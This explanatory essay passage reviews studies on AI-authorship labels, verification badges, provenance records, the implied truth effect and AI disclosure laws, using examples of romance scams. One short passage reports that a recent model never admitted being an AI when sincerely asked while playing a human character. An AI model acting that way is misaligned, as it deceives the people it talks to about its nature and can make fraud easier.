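In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants received a reply from either an AI or a human, with a label that was sometimes false, so that the effect of who wrote the reply could be separated from the effect of who they thought wrote it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. According to USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, the two effects were similar in size and essentially cancelled out. Believing a reply came from an AI had a smaller effect on people who felt positively about AI. The human writers had no training in offering support, so the study did not compare the AI with counsellors.

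Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found the same penalty across nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote every reply, but people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The difference came mostly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Some people also suspected, unprompted, that the supposed human had used AI, and this made them feel less supported. Carol might react the same way to Daniel's thank-you email if she guessed that his agent had written it, even though he was grateful.

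However, a label does not stop people from growing closer to a program. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German university students exchange answers to personal questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. The students then rated how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, ordered by how much the circles overlapped. The average rating was 4.17 among students who thought their partner was human and 3.72 among those who thought it was an AI. Closeness rose during the exchange in both groups.

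The researchers had prepared all the partners' answers in advance, so no partner could respond to what the students wrote. A label might do less damage in a conversation where the partner does respond, or more damage if people felt foolish about having confided in a program. The students also played a game in which they could trust their partner with real money, but nearly half handed over the maximum, which left too little variation to compare trust.

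In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people chose repeatedly between a deck of replies marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI". Both labels were true. People chose the human deck more often, but they rated the AI's replies higher when they did choose them. An honest label may therefore affect whom people turn to for comfort more than how comforting they find the reply.

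### Why a label can change a relationship and leave an argument alone

An argument for free buses rests on what happened in cities that tried them, whether a person or a program wrote it. But if Vivian asks Carol whether she is worried about the anaesthetic, Carol is comforted mostly by the thought that somebody is concerned about her. A label saying that Vivian is a program takes that thought away, even though the words are the same.

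Rae (2024), in *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions*, found this division in a single experiment. People read news, travel, health and joke texts, all written by humans, and believed that the creator was a person, a person with AI help, or an AI. When they thought AI was involved, they felt more negatively about the creator and were less satisfied, but they judged the content no differently.

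In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images supported by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, so learning that an image is AI-generated gives people a reason to doubt the claim it supports.

Advice is harder to classify. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same advice as less empathic and less reliable when they thought it came from an AI, and the two drops were almost equal (0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations). They rated it no higher when they thought it came from a human with AI help than when they thought it came from an AI alone. Patients usually can't check medical advice, so they must rely on whoever gives it. This may also be why Ballot and colleagues found an effect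 of the label when they asked about COVID-19.

If this explanation is right, an accurate label would weaken Vivian's pitch much more than it would weaken an argument for free buses, because the pitch relies on her having an uncle, and a program can't have one. However, none of these experiments revealed a correspondent's identity after a week of friendly messages, so it is uncertain how Carol would react.

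### Do people read "verified" as "honest"?

The best-known test of this worry used Twitter's blue tick, which once meant that the company had confirmed who owned a prominent account. In *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019) ran two online experiments a year apart, with 748 and 2,041 people. Participants saw tweets from unfamiliar accounts, with or without the tick. The tick had no significant effect on whether people would share a tweet or act on it, and most people could distinguish an authentic account from a believable claim.

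That is reassuring, but the participants in the experiment had no relationship with the account and risked nothing by believing its tweet. Carol already likes Vivian and wants her to be genuine, so she might take a badge as a reason to stop worrying.

A badge can also change meaning without changing appearance. *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 299 Americans after Twitter began selling the tick and found that more than half misunderstood what an account had to do to get one. World ID could cause similar confusion, because companies can choose weaker or stronger checks, and a Tinder user could mistake a boosted profile for a recommended one.

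There seems to be little experimental evidence yet on badges that certify only that a human enrolled. World's poll of single people measured how many want verified profiles, not whether they understand what a badge means. Someone might want a badge because they think it keeps out swindlers.

People make a related mistake with provenance records, which show where a picture came from. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with these records. The records often helped people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when a record revealed that someone had combined several images. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some people also stopped believing honest pictures, because they confused the reliability of the record with that of the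 picture. Daniel's photograph could fail a check because he had edited it in the wrong program, and Carol might conclude that he was hiding something.

Readers may barely notice a simpler mark of origin, the photographer's credit. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Some of the photographs carried a credit, and some of the AI images carried a label. Afterwards people remembered the picture's origin poorly, and many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Labels did little to correct these mistakes. People who believed a picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less favourable towards the news outlet, even when the photograph was real.

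People don't reliably take "verified" to mean "honest". They may just as easily misunderstand the mark, forget it or distrust something genuine because of it. A dating site could reduce misunderstanding by replacing "verified" with a phrase that states what it checked, such as "a person enrolled this account in March", but that would be less attractive on a profile.

### Do people take an unlabelled message for a human one?

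When some items carry a warning, people may assume the rest have passed inspection. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that for credibility warnings, the effect persists even after researchers explain how the labelling works.

AI labels have a similar side effect, though it looks small. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed people in Germany Instagram-style posts. Labels made AI-generated images seem less authentic, by about 0.27 standard deviations, and unlabelled images seem more authentic, by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same kind of spillover in two experiments with 11,044 people. Its labels also made people less willing to believe true posts.

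*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested how labels affect judgements of truth. In the study, 1,354 people rated news posts that made true or false claims, each with a human-made or an AI-generated image. Labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI images. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, as if a real image meant the claim was true.

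With written messages, people seem less inclined so far to assume that a missing label means a human author. When Gallegos and colleagues gave people a message with no label, 39 percent thought a human had written it, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. That was in 2024, before labels were common, and the assumption could grow stronger as people see more of them.

The assumption that an unlabelled correspondent is human would be partly right, which makes it harder to correct. In an invented example, 1,000 strangers write to Carol, of whom 800 are people, 100 are programs with honest operators and 100 are programs that fraudsters run. Without labels, a message has an 80 percent chance of coming from a person. If all the honest operators label their programs and the fraudsters don't, 800 of the 900 unlabelled strangers are people, or 89 percent. But the chance that an unlabelled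 stranger is a fraudster's program also rises, from 10 to 11 percent, so Carol would be wrong to feel safer.

People can also distrust honest writers. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles that human hosts had written. Participants trusted a host less if they believed AI had written the profile, but only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect. Dating sites now contain such a mixture, so people may trust a sincere person less if that person's messages read like a chatbot's.

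### What disclosure laws require

Europe and California require some programs to identify themselves, but their laws cover different people.

| Law | Applies from | Who has to comply | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious |
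| California's bot law | July 2019 | Anyone who uses a bot online to deceive people in California in order to make a sale or influence a vote | Disclose that it is a bot |
| California's companion-chatbot law | January 2026 | Operators of chatbots that offer continuing, human-like company | Say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and remind users known to be minors at least every three hours |

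The European chatbot duty began on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 50 also contains the duty to mark AI output, and the amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company that breaks the Article 50 rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

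Such a fine matters much less to an unidentified fraudster than to a company with an office and a bank account. California's bot law comes closest to describing an automated Vivian, since it forbids using a hidden bot to deceive someone into a purchase. But whoever runs her is probably abroad and is already committing fraud, which carries far heavier penalties. The law also defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and apps, so it may not cover a private text message.

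The notice can also reach the wrong person. A worker in a scam compound who asks ChatGPT to draft a reply to Carol knows that ChatGPT is an AI. The worker pastes only the reply into her chat, so Carol doesn't know an AI drafted it. Article 50's chatbot rule doesn't cover her, because it applies to people who interact with the system and she is interacting with the worker.

The rules can still make fraud harder for fraudsters who depend on a law-abiding company. A provider could train its model to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone sincerely asks, even while it plays a human character. Greenberg reports that one recent model never did so, which suggests room for improvement. A fraudster could switch to an open-weight model and remove that behaviour, but would then have to run the model and keep it working.

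Openness also has drawbacks for honest operators. People who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's longer card found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar result in journalism, where detailed disclosures about AI led readers to check sources more but also reduced trust and subscriptions, even though readers said they preferred the detail. Disclosing a purpose works only if the operator states it truthfully, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such statements to be binding and open to audit. An auditor can inspect a campaign's instructions to its chatbot, but would first have to find Vivian's operator.
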